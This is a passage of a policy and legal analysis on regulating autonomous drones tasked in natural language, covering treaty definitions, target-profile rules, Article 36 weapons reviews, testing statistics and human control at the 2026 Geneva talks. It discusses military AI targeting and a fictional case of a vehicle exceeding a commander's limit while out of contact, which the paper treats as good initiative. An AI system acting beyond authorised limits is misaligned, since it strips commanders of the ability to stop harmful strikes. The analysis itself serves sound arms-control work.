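Lundgren and Wood argue that the official definitions are too broad to be useful in most debates. The definitions put landmines, missile interceptors and armed drones in one category. Read literally, some would include attack dogs, or the bats that American researchers planned to fit with incendiary devices in the Second World War. Lundgren and Wood also think paragraph 25 is too broad, because a weapon meant only to destroy objects is "capable of" killing someone with the debris.

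One proposed definition has a base to which people can add modules for particular purposes. The base covers machine-based weapon systems that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input". The word "machine-based" excludes animals such as dogs and bats. The definition also includes the phrase "if properly functioning" so that the rules still cover a weapon while its sensor is broken.

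The modules then specify details such as the level of autonomy, which functions the machine performs, whether it targets people or objects, and whether it works in a swarm. A report on the fuel-truck drones could describe them as a swarm for use against vehicles, highly autonomous in finding and tracking targets but with no autonomy in the decision to strike. A tester would learn far more from that description than from the term "autonomous weapon".

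The case for a single broad definition is that weapons as different as a mine and a language-model drone can share it and still be subject to different rules. France's delegate wanted paragraph 25 to be broad, technologically neutral and able to evolve, and pointed out that it only determines which systems an instrument would cover. Prohibitions and restrictions come later in the text. Chile's delegate added that the paragraph isn't limited to systems with artificial intelligence, and that a system it covers need not be prohibited.

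A neutral definition is also useful when the technology changes quickly. Paragraph 25 covers weapons with language models and weapons with fixed target classes without mentioning either. If a treaty covered only weapons with language models, a manufacturer could replace the model with some other planner and keep selling a drone that chose its own targets. A treaty limited to fixed target classes would already be out of date. The ICRC, which wants additional prohibitions elsewhere in the text, urged states not to narrow the definition.

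Lundgren and Wood's base definition is nearly the same as the Pentagon's, so the two approaches are closer than their criticism suggests. The disagreement is over where to put the finer distinctions. Precise modules have few drawbacks in a purchase contract or a test plan, but each one included in a treaty's definition would give a government another way to argue that its weapon wasn't covered. A treaty would do better to use them in its individual rules.

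Lundgren and Wood describe ten modules and say their list is incomplete. None of the ten records how an operator specifies the target. A Harpy with a library of radar signals, a drone looking for "fuel trucks" and a drone told to "hold the bridge" all fit the base definition, and all could have the same entries for swarming and lethality. An eleventh module could record whether the weapon accepts a fixed target class, a described target or a mission-level order. For a drone that accepts all three, the entry would have to list the broadest order it can carry out, because its operator might give it.

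## Do rules based on target profiles still work?

Several of the rules proposed for autonomous weapons depend on the target profile, because they limit what may trigger a weapon or how far its targets may change after launch. An order in words could undermine such rules. The argument has three steps:

1. Rules on target profiles work only if the conditions for applying force are fixed before activation and people can find out what they are.
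2. When an operator sets the task in words, the model settles some of those conditions during use.
3. The rules therefore have no stable profile to apply to.

The argument holds for some mission-level orders. For most targets described in words, its second step is either false or equally true of weapons that don't take natural-language orders.

### What a commander has to know in advance

The first step follows from how the ICRC reads existing law. Because the user doesn't pick the specific target, a commander has to judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. That is possible only if few things can trigger the weapon. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, makes a similar point about older defensive systems that fire at incoming projectiles. Their target profiles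 are fixed and simple, so the operator is more likely to understand what might trigger them.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doubts that a commander can finish this work before launch. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari argues that this duty applies to the specific object being attacked, and so continues until the system has found that object. For example, an officer may be right that the fuel trucks behind a ridge generally supply enemy tanks, but not know whether the truck the drone is approaching does.

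On this view, even a clear profile is never enough by itself to make a strike lawful. But a rule that limits profiles only needs a profile that somebody can examine before launch, not a guarantee that each strike will be lawful.

### A phrase can be a profile

Whether an order in words provides such a profile depends on the design. Moyes's mine has the profile P = {w : w > 10 kg}, the set of all weights that set it off. For a detector searching for a phrase t, the profile is

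P = {x : s(x, t) ≥ θ}

where x is a camera image, s is the detector's score and θ is the threshold. If nothing changes the network, the phrase or the threshold after launch, every possible image is either in the set or outside it before the drone takes off. The flight only determines which of those images the camera records. The model settles none of the conditions during use, so the second step of the argument fails.

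A language model that gives SAM 3 one noun phrase after another could change "fuel truck" to "tanker" and then "lorry" during a single search, and each phrase matches its own set of objects. If a detector divides its scores among a list of phrases, editing the list also changes which objects match. Engineers can prevent both changes by locking the phrases before launch.

A locked profile may still be hard to inspect. An inspector can test what triggers a mine by placing weights on it, but can't list every image that would score above the threshold θ. The same is true of a neural network trained on a fixed class such as "tank". The drones in the Swarm Forge trial took no orders in natural language, yet a defence official could only guess afterwards why they had proposed attacking white Chevrolets. If opacity alone made rules on profiles unworkable, the rules would have failed as soon as armies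 put neural classifiers into weapons.

Natural-language tasking can greatly increase the number of target profiles. Suppose testers want 300 trials without a serious error for each profile, which gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. A weapon with 20 fixed classes needs 6,000 trials. If operators can combine 200 nouns with ten colours and eight positions, they can type 16,000 phrases, which would need 4.8 million trials. Testers could skip some of these trials, since a detector that finds red trucks will probably find green ones. But the experiments on negation and paraphrase show that good results with one wording don't reliably carry over to another.

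Goals set in words are therefore looser in one sense, since an operator can launch a weapon with a target profile that nobody has tested. But they can also be narrower than fixed classes, so a rule that treated every target described in words as suspect would discourage operators from adding details that spare people.

Developers can also use a language model without giving the weapon a new profile. The model might translate "POL trucks" into entry 14 on an approved list, "fuel tanker", and show the operator that entry before launch. The weapon then flies with an ordinary fixed profile. If the translation is wrong, the weapon has the wrong profile, but testers know that profile and the operator can see it. This works only if the software can't switch to another entry during the flight.

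### When the system chooses the kind of target

The fuel-truck order asks for a result. A system free to choose its means might attack the trucks, a tractor towing one that has broken down, or the bridge. It chooses a search phrase from the order g and the history h of what the drones have seen so far, so t = f(g, h), and the profile at any moment is

P = {x : s(x, f(g, h)) ≥ θ}

For orders like this, the argument against the old rules succeeds. Someone defending those rules could reply that f is fixed too, so the whole system is one enormous profile. That is mathematically correct for a program without randomness, but it doesn't help a commander. To find out whether the tractor belongs to the profile, the commander would have to know everything the drones will see before they meet it. A rule that limits the types of targets needs someone to name the types, and here the types emerge only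 during the mission.

*Regulating Lethal and Harmful Autonomy* (Welsh, 2019) divides targeting into three steps: defining classes of target, selecting an object that fits one, and engaging it. A mine selects and engages, but people define what it attacks. Welsh knew of no weapon in 2019 that did all three, but imagined that one might learn its own classes from data it gathered in the field. A model given a mission-level order can define a class of target without learning from field data, by inferring the class from the order's purpose.

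Sari reports a widespread assumption that autonomous weapons don't define their own target sets, and expects that for the foreseeable future they will do narrower tasks, such as matching objects to a profile. The weapons now in combat fit that expectation, but the Pentagon's contest for software that accepts "desired effects" and "priorities" fits it less well.

The profile may also be spread across several machines. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the device that first detects a target and the one that validates it may change with the circumstances. The decision to attack a truck could depend on one drone's heat reading, another's camera image and a planner's estimate of where the truck is heading. Replacing one drone with another that has a different camera would then change the profile,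 even if the order stayed the same.

### People as targets and as clues

The ICRC's best-known proposal is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In August 2026, the ICRC suggested prohibiting weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any whose target profile otherwise represents people. It struggles to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put wounded or surrendering soldiers at significant risk. It also fears that police would use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. An earlier ICRC statement also gave an ethical reason, the need to safeguard humanity. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argued for the same prohibition.

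"Fuel trucks" passes this test, even though the strike will probably kill the drivers. The ban concerns what triggers the weapon, so it offers little protection to people inside or beside a vehicle. It is harder to apply when the weapon uses people to identify the vehicle. If an operator types "truck with soldiers unloading fuel", a match requires people in the image. Their presence helps to trigger the strike, so the ICRC's wording seems to cover the weapon even though its target is a truck.

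A detector could pick up the same clue without any mention of people. If most of its training photos of army tankers show soldiers standing around them, villagers queuing beside a water tanker might raise that tanker's score. Testers can check for this by comparing the detector's scores on pictures of the same truck with and without people next to it.

The proposal covers weapons that are "designed or used" in the forbidden way. If a weapon's detector has fixed classes, an inspector can check whether any of them represents people. An open-vocabulary detector can usually find people whether or not its developer intended that, because many of its training images contain them. To show that the weapon isn't designed to target people, the developer would have to build something that stops it from targeting them.

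Blocking words such as "soldier" and "sniper" is easy, but operators can get round the block without meaning to. A "motorcycle" usually has a rider, and a "heat source in the tree line" may well be someone hiding. A more dependable safeguard is to check the target with a second detector that looks for people, and have the software refuse any strike aimed at a person rather than a vehicle. This also works for mission-level orders, though the detector will miss people who are hidden or only a few pixels tall. A weapon told to "hold the bridge" would have to leave attackers on foot to human soldiers. The ICRC wants this restriction, but many commanders would object to it.

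The July 2026 draft of the elements contained no such ban. On 3 September, the chair did not mention adding one when listing the main changes in the revised draft, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Three months later, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called it urgent to "revisit a specific prohibition".

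Russia opposes any additional prohibitions. Its delegate saw no convincing arguments for them and said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That could be true of strikes on vehicles, but for weapons aimed at people it would require recognising surrender and injury, which a camera often can't show.

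### Military by nature

The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can stop being military targets before the strike, and the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object during a drone's search.

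A tanker built for an army is arguably military by nature, but a commercial tanker the army hired last week is a military objective only because of its use. "Fuel trucks" covers both, so the order as spoken would break the rule. The officer could comply by naming an army tanker model, but any hired tankers would then get through. The rule would also normally stop the system from choosing the bridge, which would prevent one of the worst surprises a mission-level order can produce.

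A developer could build much of this in. Lawyers would approve a list of objects, and software outside the language model would block strikes on anything else, regardless of the order. If the detector can't distinguish the army tanker from the commercial one at the distances where the drone will operate, the tanker shouldn't be on the list.

The restriction has a real military disadvantage, because an enemy could protect its fuel by moving it in hired lorries. Commanders could still attack the lorries with drones if an operator picked out each lorry, since paragraph 25 does not cover weapons used that way. The ICRC's proposal would therefore make such attacks slower and more demanding for operators.

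Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should restrict these weapons to "military objects". The July 2026 draft omitted this restriction. The ICRC asked to restore it with the clearer wording "military objectives by nature", but the chair's 3 September list of changes did not include it.

### Limits on type, time and area

The December draft also said that states should limit "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Most of these limits don't depend on how the operator gives the order. For the fuel-truck order, a developer can draw a box on the map, set a timer for 90 minutes and allow no more than five strikes. Ordinary software can enforce these three limits even if the model misinterprets the order completely.

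The limit on types of target is much weaker. Both "fuel tankers" and "anything useful to the enemy" name a type, so an operator could comply by typing either one unless the rule specifies how narrow a type must be.

The other limits can partly compensate for a poorly understood profile. Suppose 30 vehicles that aren't fuel trucks pass through the box every hour. The number that the detector will wrongly flag depends on its false alarm rate and on how long the search lasts:

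| False alarm rate | 90 minutes (45 vehicles) | Nine hours (270 vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.45 | 2.7 |
| 3% | 1.35 | 8.1 |
| 20% | 9 | 54 |

The officer might know that the rate is about 1% for a well-tested phrase, but it could be 20% for an untested one, and searching for nine hours, the Harpy's endurance, would then be reckless. A cap of five strikes would limit the damage whatever the rate. States could adopt a rule that allows longer searches and larger areas only for phrases with good test results, and limits all other phrases to very short searches.

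These limits probably survived most of the negotiations. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on 3 September that he had split one provision in two because some delegations thought its essential part came at the beginning. He said he had kept the rest as a separate measure. His description fits the December sentence, which begins with anticipating and controlling a weapon's effects and then lists the limits.

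### Changing the mission after launch

Under the December draft, the system should not be able to modify its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". By 3 September, the chair was using "material" throughout the text because he thought terms like "substantially" were too ambiguous. But changing the word does not clarify what the mission parameters are.

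For the fuel-truck order, they could be the officer's 20 words or the details that software worked out from those words, such as the label "fuel truck", the 500 metres and the 90 minutes. Suppose the drivers pump their fuel into tanks on farm lorries, and the drones then target the lorries. Under the first reading, the system has complied, because the order hasn't changed. Under the second, it has replaced the kind of target without asking anyone, which is surely a material change.

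According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said on 4 September that paragraph 36(d) still allows autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". This interpretation is sensible for a drone that dodges a missile. But if a person has authorised only a result, nearly anything that helps achieve it is within the parameters. The provision would then restrict a fixed-class weapon, whose target is written down, much more than a system that chooses its own targets.

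States could avoid this by defining mission parameters as the resolved details. A developer would store them before launch, outside the language model, and the software would block any strike that didn't match. It would also have to request approval before extending the deadline, as the planner in the drone simulation did by itself when it couldn't reach its goal in time.

The reference to machine learning also needs care, because it is debatable whether a language model is learning when its record of the mission grows. A rule covering any change in the target description, whatever its cause, would avoid this question.

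### Lists, logs and effects

The most practical way to fix the rules for targets described in words is to require an approved vocabulary of tested phrases. Each entry would have to specify the model version it was tested on, because after an update "fuel tanker" may match different things, and the same phrase would then define a different target profile. The vocabulary could also ban words for people, as a first filter before the check on the target itself.

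Welsh proposed that autonomous weapons keep timestamped logs so that people can audit how they chose their targets. When a weapon is given its task in words, the log should contain, as well as the order, the phrase that the software finally used, any competing phrases, the threshold, the model version and the name of whoever approved them. The control station can save all this before launch, so the record survives when the drone explodes. If investigators have pictures of a milk tanker taken before a strike destroyed it, they could then run them through the same model to see whether the tanker matched the profile, which they can't do with a soldier's idea of a fuel truck.

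Another approach is to regulate effects instead of profiles. Paragraph 32 of the elements prohibits using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. This applies equally to a mine, a described target and a mission-level order. For the fuel trucks, the officer would need a good idea of how many and what kinds of vehicles the drones might hit, and what burning fuel could do to the village. The ICRC would go further and prohibit all unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain.

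The ban's scope depends largely on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. If it requires an explanation of why the network gave a truck a high score, the ban would cover most neural detectors, including those with fixed classes. If reliable test results are enough, a weapon with an approved vocabulary could pass, but one that accepts any phrase probably could not.

Profiles still matter under rules on effects, because a commander can't anticipate a weapon's effects without knowing what it will attack. Rules on effects are also harder to enforce than rules on profiles. An inspector can check a list or a timer before the weapon is launched, but the effects appear only afterwards, when the commander can always claim to have expected them. The elements became slightly weaker on this point during the last week. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair thought it difficult to ensure that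 people understand something, so under the revised text it only has to be possible to understand it. A weapon could meet that standard even if the officer using it had never read the test results.

One of Welsh's two draft treaties comes close to solving the problem of mission-level orders, though none of these repairs solves it fully. The draft would prohibit machines from defining their own targeting criteria but allow them to select and engage targets that fit criteria approved by people. The responsible officer would have to understand which classes of target the weapon will attack. Welsh wrote the draft so that it would not ban any weapon that existed at the time, which should make it easier for governments to accept.

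Under such a rule, the officer could still give the fuel-truck order aloud. The software might then propose attacking army fuel tankers inside a defined area until dark, and leaving the road and the bridge alone. Once the officer approved it, the proposal would replace the mission-level order with a described target, and the rules on target profiles would apply again.

This sacrifices some of the flexibility that makes these systems attractive. If the drivers move their fuel into farm lorries while the radio link is down, the drones have to let the lorries cross the bridge.

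## Can lawyers review a weapon before its tasks are known?

Before an army fields a drone that accepts the fuel-truck order, its lawyers should check whether using the drone would be legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires this check, called a weapons review, whenever a party to the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state has to determine whether using the weapon would "in some or all circumstances" break any international law that binds the state. It has to reject a weapon that would always be illegal and restrict the use of one that would be illegal only in some circumstances.

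Lawyers have always reviewed weapons without knowing the targets in advance. They don't need to know whom soldiers will shoot with a rifle, because soldiers decide that later and the law on attacks applies to their decisions. With an autonomous weapon, software makes part of the decision, so the reviewer has to examine how well the software does it. The reviewer can study the target class if it is fixed, but if the weapon takes orders in words, the reviewer has to judge how it will handle orders that nobody has given yet.

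### Who reviews weapons

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan 2026). The United States and Israel are not parties but conduct reviews anyway. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it even without a treaty. Its reviews cover weapons and weapon systems, but not means and methods of warfare more generally. The Pentagon's approval process for some autonomous weapons is separate from these legal reviews.

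Buchan argues that even states outside the protocol have a duty to review weapons, though a narrower one. The Geneva Conventions oblige every party "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war, and a state can hardly do that if it fields weapons without checking them. This duty only requires a check before fielding, and only against the law of war, whereas Article 36 applies from the first studies of a weapon onwards and covers all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

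### A normal review

The protocol doesn't prescribe a procedure. Some states have standing committees, and others could leave the work to a single official. For a drone that attacks tanks, the lawyers would start with the design, including the warhead, the sensors and how the software recognises a tank. Then they would look at the intended use, such as strikes on armoured columns in open country. Engineers would supply test results, computer models and an account of how they trained the classifier. The lawyers have to understand this material well enough to question it.

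The lawyers then compare the evidence with the law. They ask, for example, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets. If the answers depend on the circumstances, the lawyers can attach conditions. Buchan suggests limiting AI systems to defence or to stable, predictable surroundings, or requiring direct human control throughout. If no condition makes the weapon lawful to use, the state may not field it.

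Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure, including against deception by an enemy. Buchan warns that without an explanation of how a neural network works, a good test record may be mostly luck. But a long series of varied tests can make that very unlikely. The more serious danger is that conditions will change after the tests, and without an explanation nobody knows which changes matter.

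### Five thousand orders

Suppose a drone's software accepts 20 target descriptions, ten places, five time limits and five constraints, such as "stay clear of the village". If each order contains one of each, operators can give 20 × 10 × 5 × 5 = 5,000 orders. If they can word each of the four parts in three ways, every order has 3⁴ = 81 versions, and the total is 405,000. A system that accepts free-form speech has no limit on the number of possible orders, because an operator can always add another clause.

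Testers therefore have to take a sample. If a system fails a fraction p of the time, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of passing 300 tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so 300 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. At that confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

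The calculation doesn't depend on how many orders are possible, but it gives only an average across them. One per cent of 5,000 is 50 orders, so the system could fail every time on nearly 50 of them and still have a reasonable chance of passing. Suppose it fails on just five, the ones that combine fuel trucks, the ridge and a deadline of dusk with any of the five constraints. A random sample of 300 orders would miss all five about 73% of the time, and the lawyers would then receive a report showing no failures.

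The failure rate also depends on the mix of orders. Suppose a system fails only on orders that require it to stay clear of a hospital, and fails on 4% of those. If a fifth of the test orders include that requirement, the overall failure rate in testing is 0.8%. In a city where every order includes it, the rate is 4%.

Testers who suspect that some combinations cause faults can choose 200 orders that together include every possible pair of parts, such as each target description with each place. Those orders would reveal a fault that always appears when the drone looks for fuel trucks near the ridge, but would probably miss one that appears only when it does so at dusk. Because the testers didn't pick the orders at random, they couldn't use the results to estimate a failure rate.

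Simulators make much larger tests possible. Running each of the 5,000 orders 300 times takes 1.5 million runs, which 1,000 simulators could finish in 25 hours at a minute per run. For a closed list of orders, the quality of the simulation is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of tests.

According to the United Nations transcript of the Geneva expert group's session on 2 September 2026, Australia and Mexico wanted the text to call for realistic simulations, while Britain wanted to require simulations only "when necessary". Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security objected in a joint statement to the removal of the word "variable" before "environments". Without it, they said, a state could test in a narrow range of surroundings that didn't match the weapon's actual use. They proposed "representative and anticipated" environments. For a weapon that takes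 orders in words, the test orders would also have to be representative. Testers could record orders that soldiers give on exercises, since developers writing their own may choose the kind of sentence they already know the model can handle.

### When an update makes a new weapon

Article 36 covers only new weapons, but Buchan argues that a weapon becomes new again after a material change. Software that defends a state's computer network needs another review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but making a drone lighter to save fuel does not require one.

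With a language model, the size of a change does not reliably predict the size of its effect. A developer might add the line "Treat any vehicle carrying fuel as a fuel truck" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each order. A farmer's tractor carrying a few jerrycans of fuel could then become a target, even though the model and the drone have not changed.

| Change | Effect on what the drones attack | New review? |
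|---|---|---|
| Lighter airframe | None | No |
| New entry in the approved vocabulary | Adds a kind of target, and may change the scores of similar entries | Yes, for the entry and its lookalikes |
| New line in the system prompt | May change the reading of any order | Yes, if it affects targets or limits |
| New model version | Unknown until someone tests it | Yes, unless tests show no material difference |
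| Same software, moved from desert to town | Different objects may match the description | Yes, under the British policy that Buchan quotes, which covers any change in use |

The row for a new model version shows a weakness in the legal test. To find out whether an update is material, engineers have to do much of the testing that a review would require. They could reduce the work by giving the old and new versions the same 300 randomly chosen orders and examining every case in which the plans differ. If none differ, they can be 95% confident that the update changes the handling of fewer than about 1% of such orders. They would still have to test the detector separately, because the weapon can select different trucks even when the plans are identical.

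A state also has to know that an update has happened. If it rents a model from a company, the company might change the model without telling the army's lawyers. The contract could prevent this, for example by freezing the version and requiring notice of any change. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, describes a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on how states are changing procurement to get military AI faster. During procurement, states conduct legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact, and SIPRI wants them to use these reforms to carry out their legal obligations too.

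Australia's guide to weapons reviews goes further than Buchan by extending the review of autonomous weapons throughout their life, including in service. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on the example of cyber weapons, which also keep changing, to help decide when a learning system needs another review. Buchan's approach seems adequate if engineers freeze the model between updates and the army also reports changes in how it uses the weapon. The approach works badly for a model that learns during missions, because Lundgren and Wood doubt anyone could test such a model adequately.

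### What the 2026 elements require

Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states "should" conduct legal reviews, including of any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that a few participants objected that reviews should be obligations, not recommendations. A few also raised the continuous updating of AI systems. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the group in March that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation.

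By 2 September the draft used the word "must", but the requirement applied only in accordance with each state's legal obligations. The draft dealt with new systems and modifications separately. Some delegations wanted to delete the part on modifications, while Ukraine, Spain, Peru and Panama defended it. Britain suggested replacing the reference to substantial changes with "material impact" because lawyers who review weapons already use that standard. The chair's next draft used "material".

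Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security noticed a smaller gap in the draft, which would have states check new systems against all international law but modified ones only against international humanitarian law, the law of war. If an update made a military drone suitable for police work, a review limited to the law of war could leave out the stricter human rights rules on force.

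Paragraph 37 of the 2026 elements covers legal reviews. Hours before the adoption, Turkey's delegate said for the record that "must" only restates existing duties, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey isn't a party to the protocol. On its reading, each state conducts reviews only as its own obligations require, so the elements give lawyers a shared standard for updates without obliging any additional state to apply it.

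### Making the review manageable

One option is to approve a limited set of orders. This builds on Buchan's idea of restricting use to predictable conditions, and the set would be smaller if it also followed the ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature. The software would have to reject any order outside the set, because a written rule alone would not prevent a tired operator from entering an unapproved target such as "lorries".

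Engineers can also reduce the number of combinations to test by having the operator enter the area, time limit and distances directly, so that the language model handles only the target description. The surroundings still affect the detector, so testers might try 20 descriptions in ten kinds of terrain. At 300 runs for each pairing, that is 60,000 runs instead of 1.5 million. The drawback is that the operator has to fill in a form instead of speaking freely.

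Another option is to review the translation layer, the software that turns words into instructions, separately from the weapon. One translator may serve many kinds of drone, and testers can test it without flying anything by comparing its output with what experts think each order means. But approving the translator and the weapon separately doesn't guarantee that they are safe together. The translator may correctly produce "fuel tanker" while the drone's detector labels water tankers as fuel tankers, so reviewers would also have to test the two together.

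Whether the law requires a review of the translator depends on what the translator does. Buchan counts software as part of a weapon system if it is integral to the weapon, and treats Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as one system because an unbroken chain leads from identifying a target to engaging it. By that reasoning, a translator whose output leads straight to a strike is part of the weapon. If a commander approves the plan first, the translator may still be a "means" of warfare, meaning equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. Buchan counts Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which suggest targets to human analysts, as means of warfare, but not navigation software. The translator resembles navigation software when it turns "echelon left" into coordinates, but it is involved in targeting when it turns "find the fuel trucks" into a target description.

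In the United States, which reviews only weapons and weapon systems, a manufacturer could argue that a translator on a separate laptop needs no review. A 1979 Army regulation that Buchan quotes covers only components with a direct injuring or damaging effect, which a language model doesn't have. But Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that paragraph 25 of the Geneva text, which covers components "operating together", may bring equipment under Article 36 merely because it could feed information to an autonomous weapon. That would include the translator, but might also include equipment that has little to do with choosing targets.

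The third option is to leave part of the legal check to the commander at the time of use. Some of the check can't be done earlier, because a ministry lawyer can learn how often a drone recognises fuel trucks at dusk but not whether the trucks behind a particular ridge supply tanks or a hospital. Buchan describes the review as a "dyadic process" that also tells commanders how they can use a weapon lawfully. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, thought that advice from a legal adviser at the right level of command could even replace a formal review.

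Buchan doubts that this would work for complex AI, since commanders and their advisers may lack the technical knowledge and be unable to consult engineers. They also can't run 300 tests before dark. It would be more realistic for the reviewers to send each unit a record of the orders they tested, the conditions and the failures. The officer would compare the fuel-truck order with that record and check the facts that only someone on the spot can know. If the record covers only daylight attacks in open country, the approval doesn't extend to an attack at dusk beside a village, even if the order is lawful.

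### Is Article 36 enough?

Those who think the existing law suffices can point out that Article 36 covers any technology and lets lawyers refuse a weapon whose makers can't show how it will behave. In their view, the problem is that states neglect a duty they already have. Ukraine's delegate said in Geneva that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none, so another treaty wouldn't necessarily produce more reviews.

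Better review practice could help without new law. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a March 2025 meeting in Geneva, the third in a series convened by Australia, where governments described how they conduct reviews. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes realistic situations in which forces might use autonomous weapons and includes legal questions about them. Reviewers in different countries could give their systems the same set of orders in these scenarios and compare the results.

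Article 36 sets no minimum reliability for a weapon to pass review. Two states could test the same drone, find the same 1% failure rate and reach opposite decisions, each believing it had complied. Reviews are usually secret, so outsiders couldn't tell how many tests the approving state had run. Austria's delegate warned of a "myriad of national approaches", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

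A review also can't add a prohibition that the law lacks. The ICRC wants states to keep the requirements on testing and reliability, but considers them insufficient without new limits, such as its proposed ban on weapons that target people. Until states adopt such a ban, a reviewer can reject such a weapon because it fails to recognise surrender, but not simply because it targets people.

A treaty could require minimum testing, a new review after material updates and some disclosure of methods. A single acceptable failure rate would be hard to set, because it would count an attack on an empty lorry the same as an attack on a full bus. In November 2026 the states at the Geneva talks could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), so each government still decides how many orders to test and how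 many failures to accept.

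## Does an operator who commands by conversation keep control?

A weapons review can leave part of the legal check to the officer on the spot, but that only helps if the officer can act on the result. If the officer learns after giving the fuel-truck order that the trucks are carrying heating oil to a hospital, the officer needs a way to call off the drones and enough time to use it. Diplomats and campaigners usually discuss this as "meaningful human control".

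### From "meaningful" to "control and human judgement"

"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. Article 36 (2016) proposed some key elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and the user should have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting. A person should be able to judge and intervene in time, and someone should be accountable. *Meaningful Human Command*, an April 2026 paper by researchers in Australia, finds similar elements in later definitions, along with training and experience with the particular weapon.

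For the fuel trucks, this means the officer knows what the drones will probably treat as a fuel truck and what else is on the road. The officer also has time to consider a strike, can stop it, and has to answer for it.

The Geneva expert group moved away from "meaningful" and for a while used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In March 2026 the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The 2026 elements use "control and human judgement", so "human" now describes only the judgement. A United Nations transcript shows that Greece's delegate preferred the earlier wording but could support the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

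The draft under discussion on 1 September divided control into parts that an engineer or inspector could check. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists the parts as a responsible chain of command, operational limits on the weapon's use, assurances that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. The chair later said the adopted text still specifies how people exercise control and judgement.

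Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In August, the ICRC had called the requirements on testing, predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control. Without them, an officer could have full authority over the drones but little idea how they would carry out an order. According to the chair's summary, the text still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

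Governments also disagree about how much the wording requires. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said before the adoption that the wording sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia calls human control important but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. A state could then choose spoken conversation with a group of drones as one of those forms.

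### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* argues that direct control is the wrong goal for military machines. Continuous supervision needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and waiting for a person gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. Armies don't control soldiers this way either. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate decides how to do the job. This philosophy goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it. The paper would extend it to robots and even give them the equivalent of a rank.

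In its main example, which is fictional, a commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle aloud to take an unconscious soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks one that is partly hidden by trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report, with a recommendation, any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle confirms the mission, the route and the main limits. Later, a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves when the news arrives partway through.

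The paper treats this as good initiative, and for an evacuation it probably is. The late approval does little harm, and the alternative was to leave a wounded soldier waiting by a tree. But suppose the drone were forbidden to attack within 500 metres of a village and, while out of contact, attacked a truck 465 metres away. That also misses the limit by 7%, but the commander would hear about it too late to stop it. A person would recognise that the 500-metre limit was a prohibition, while the 5% limit was only a preference. A commander has to specify which limits a machine may relax when the link fails.

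The paper describes an earlier version of the idea that left less to the machine. It relied on "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions that patients leave for their future medical care. People would approve a set of well-bounded actions for a range of scenarios before the mission, when they had time to think.

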